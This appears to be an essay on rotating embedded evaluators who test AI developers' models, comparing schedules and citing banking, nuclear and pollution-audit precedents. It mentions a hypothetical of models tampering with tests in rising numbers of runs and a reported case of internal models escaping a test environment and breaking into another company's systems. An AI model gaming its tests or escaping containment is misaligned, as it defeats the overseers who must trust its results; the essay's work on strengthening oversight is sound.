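In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and both use the same rating scale. In a 2014 paper, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that the two gave to the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset those downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

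More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, so the federal supervisors weren't simply being fussy. The researchers traced the difference in leniency to how much weight each side gave the local economy and, to some extent, to the supervisors' resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

The same thing could happen if two organisations with different thresholds took turns testing an AI developer's models. In the earlier hypothetical, the number of runs with test-tampering rose over six models from 10 in 500 to 13, 17, 22, 29 and 37. Suppose evaluator A flags all of these runs, while evaluator B flags about 60% of them. If A tests the odd-numbered models and B the even-numbered ones, the published counts are 10, 8, 17, 13, 29 and 22. Tampering appears to fall each time B reports, although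 it rose with every new model.

Readers could still find the trend by comparing each evaluator's reports only with its own earlier ones (10, 17, 29 for A and 8, 13, 22 for B). This depends on the fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues could separate the supervisors' standards from the banks' condition because the banks didn't choose which supervisor examined them or when. If an AI developer could call in B whenever it expected bad results, nobody could tell how much of a result came from B's standards and how much from the model.

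### How many models fit into five years?

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, and by September METR was publishing a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1. The gaps were about five months each. At that pace, a five-year term borrowed from banking would cover twelve model generations, and the seven years allowed at nuclear plants would cover about seventeen. These counts leave out several other models that Anthropic released in between.

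A five-year limit would not yet have removed anyone. All nine of METR's reports on OpenAI models since March 2023 fall within a single term, which would run until March 2028, so someone who tested GPT-4 could have worked on all of them.

A limit counted in generations would track a reviewer's exposure more closely, but developers decide when to release a model and what to call it. A company could end the term of a reviewer it disliked early by presenting a minor update as a new generation, or keep a friendly reviewer longer by delaying a release. A contract could guard against both by setting a term of three generations, with a minimum of one year and a maximum of two.

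### Four schedules

Suppose a developer hosts a team of six. The table compares four ways to rotate them.

| Schedule | Who has worked on the last model | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all six for each model | Nobody | No reviewer has time to get used to the developer | The team starts from nothing every time |
| Replace two for each model | Four of the six | Some fresh reviewers without losing most of the team's knowledge | Newcomers may learn the veterans' unwritten exceptions |
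| Alternate two organisations | Nobody on the incoming team, though some may know the model before it | Can expose a threshold that one whole organisation shares | Differences between the organisations look like changes in the models |
| Keep a permanent team and change an outside panel | All six, but none of the panel | The most knowledge of internal systems | The panel may see only what the team or developer shows it |

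Replacing everyone at once requires as many new evaluators as replacing them gradually. If all six leave after every third model, the average is two departures per model, the same as if two left after each one. But at every third release, nobody on the team would have worked on the previous model, and that release could turn out to be the dangerous one.

A changing panel takes comparatively little work. Three outsiders could each read the same 200 transcripts in about 50 hours, at fifteen minutes per transcript, and publish their own count beside the permanent team's. They would need to understand code but not the developer's internal network. They should receive a random sample of everything the team had read, not only the flagged cases.

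A panel would be least useful where the evidence is most sensitive. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders with only the published version could have checked only a small part of its reasoning.

For an embedded team, the best choice is probably to replace two people per model and add a small panel. Replacing people gradually limits how long anyone spends with one developer, and the panel could catch exceptions that newcomers pick up from their colleagues. Alternating whole organisations makes more sense for tests that need little inside knowledge, as long as both also judge some of the same transcripts.

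### Six reviewers, two leaving each time

In the gradual schedule, each pair of reviewers serves for three models. This is who would be on the team once the schedule is running:

| Model | Third and last model | Second model | First model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
| 4 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
| 5 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
| 6 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |

At any time, four of the six evaluators have worked on the previous model, and two of those four have also worked on the one before it. With a new generation every five months, each person stays for about fifteen months. To start the schedule, two members of the original team must leave after the first model and two more after the second. They could draw lots so that nobody chooses which critics leave first.

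The lead should be someone on their second model, because that person already knows the previous model and will still be there for the next one. Nobody would lead more than one report. If the longest-serving member always led, every report would reflect the judgment of someone about to leave, and the next lead would have to take over without them.

The four colleagues who already know the developer could easily outvote the two newcomers in every argument, so the newcomers should start with a blind review like Ben's. The report should give the newcomers' count separately if it differs much from the others'.

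The team would still need reference cases under this schedule. By the sixth model in the earlier hypothetical, pair 4, the longest-serving reviewers, have seen tampering rise from 22 runs to 37. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in twenty, so even they would have only moderately good evidence of an increase. Nobody on the team worked on the first model, which tampered in 10 runs. Unplanned departures would reduce the team's experience further. If one of the four returning members took another job, only half of the team would have worked on the previous model.

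### Are there enough people?

If reviewers serve for three models and then stay away from that developer for the next three, each team of six needs a pool of twelve. An organisation with such teams at two developers would need 24 qualified people. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who thinks only a tiny fraction of them directly evaluate models.

METR could halve the number of reviewers from 24 to 12, and still fill both teams indefinitely, by sending people straight from one developer to the other. But they would carry fresh knowledge of one company's methods to its competitor, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies sharing auditors can worry about such leaks. A strict cooling-off period between developers would prevent this but bring the number back to 24.

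The shortage is a good reason to rotate the lead first and the other posts as more people become available. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left AI companies could take narrow technical roles under a lead with fewer ties. Bak-Coleman describes a similar compromise in American heart medicine, where a guideline panelist with a tie to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

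Rotation also trains more people. After six models, sixteen reviewers would have worked inside the developer, compared with six on a permanent team. That helps only if those who leave continue to evaluate AI, but many could earn far more at an AI company.

### Lost knowledge and wider exposure

New reviewers also need time before they are useful. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because they needed extra visits to clarify questions and deal with gaps in earlier versions of their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the two organisations had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A team that already knew the systems might have needed less time.

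Gradual replacement avoids most of this loss, since the four people who stay can explain the systems to the two who join. Newcomers could also arrive a few weeks before their predecessors leave, though the developer would have to host eight people during the overlap.

Those sixteen people also know more secrets between them than a permanent team of six would. If the whole team changed for every model, 36 people would have had inside access after six models. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators learn some things that are hard to control, such as how engineers approach a problem or what they say in passing.

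Still, ten more people would be a small addition to the thousands Anthropic employs. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong restrictions could be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. Evaluators can work on company laptops, take no copies off site and accept a waiting period before joining a rival. Technical secrets lose value as methods change, so a one-year waiting period would give considerable protection.

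### Using the schedule to remove a critic

Rotation gives a developer a respectable excuse to get rid of an evaluator. Developers already have other ways to put pressure on evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the terms for METR's embedded team no longer include that veto. Removing the veto protects the team's right to publish but does not guarantee that the team can stay.

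A schedule published in advance makes a removal easier to spot. If the reviewer who wrote the harshest section leaves after one model instead of three, everyone can see she left early. The developer should have to give a reason publicly, and the reviewer should be able to publish a final statement. AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that continues even when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. Without it, an evaluator may be too worried about money to object.

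An evaluator working on the last model of her fixed term can't be renewed, but she may hope the developer will hire her next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would shrink an already small pool of candidates, but without one, rotation would regularly free experienced evaluators for the developer to hire immediately.

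### Who should choose the successor?

The developer is the worst choice to select the next evaluator, since it could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one without breaking the schedule. Anthropic currently selects its own evaluators. It says it looks for people who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These criteria are reasonable, but candidates who meet them could still differ widely in how readily they report a problem.

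The departing evaluator knows best what the job requires, but may pick a successor who thinks the same way. That would be a serious fault, because rotation is meant to bring in fresh judgment. Evaluators' managers have a similar bias, and they may also want to keep the developer happy so that their organisation is invited back.

A random draw from a list of qualified people would avoid both problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues found good evidence for something similar in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted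 less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking whether a model was deceptive would also be harder than rechecking a smokestack. But AI auditing can also change how auditors are paid and how they are selected at the same time. Brundage and colleagues want a program to accredit auditors and an independent body to oversee them. That body would be the natural choice to keep the list of auditors and assign them at random.

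The developer would still need some right to object. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a country's consent to each inspector it sends there, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI company could likewise reject a candidate for a specific security risk or conflict of interest, and the overseeing body would record the reason and draw another candidate. The public should be told if a company rejects four candidates in a row.

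### Would rotation leave the larger problem untouched?

Gyges would probably regard all this as a distraction, because replacing all six people on METR's team wouldn't change the problems Gyges describes. Gyges thinks METR can't check Anthropic because it is too small, too close to the company and there only with Anthropic's permission. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges also reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That program drew on money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

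Switching to another organisation might not help either. Bak-Coleman notes that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, it has a financial interest in an organisation that examines its main competitor. A successor who hoped to be invited back would also face the same pressure as her predecessor.

Both critics are right that rotation can't make a dependent evaluator independent. It addresses familiarity, which is a separate problem. A government inspector with secure funding and legal powers could still get used to a fault after seeing it in five models. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found no sign that self-interest explained why the state supervisors were more lenient. But if developers control who rotates in, rotation could leave evaluators less independent than before.

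Embedding several organisations at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, tells readers more about the evaluators than having them take turns. If two organisations judge the same model differently, the model can't be the reason for the difference.

That works only if the organisations examine some of the same material. OpenAI's four assessors have largely separate jobs, so they could all finish without disagreeing about any transcript. Having each one also judge the same 100 transcripts would take about 25 hours per reviewer.

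The organisations also need to differ from one another. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research. Such ties don't make anyone's judgment wrong, but four organisations that recruit from the same circle may agree on what counts as a minor problem for much the same reason that colleagues in a single organisation do.
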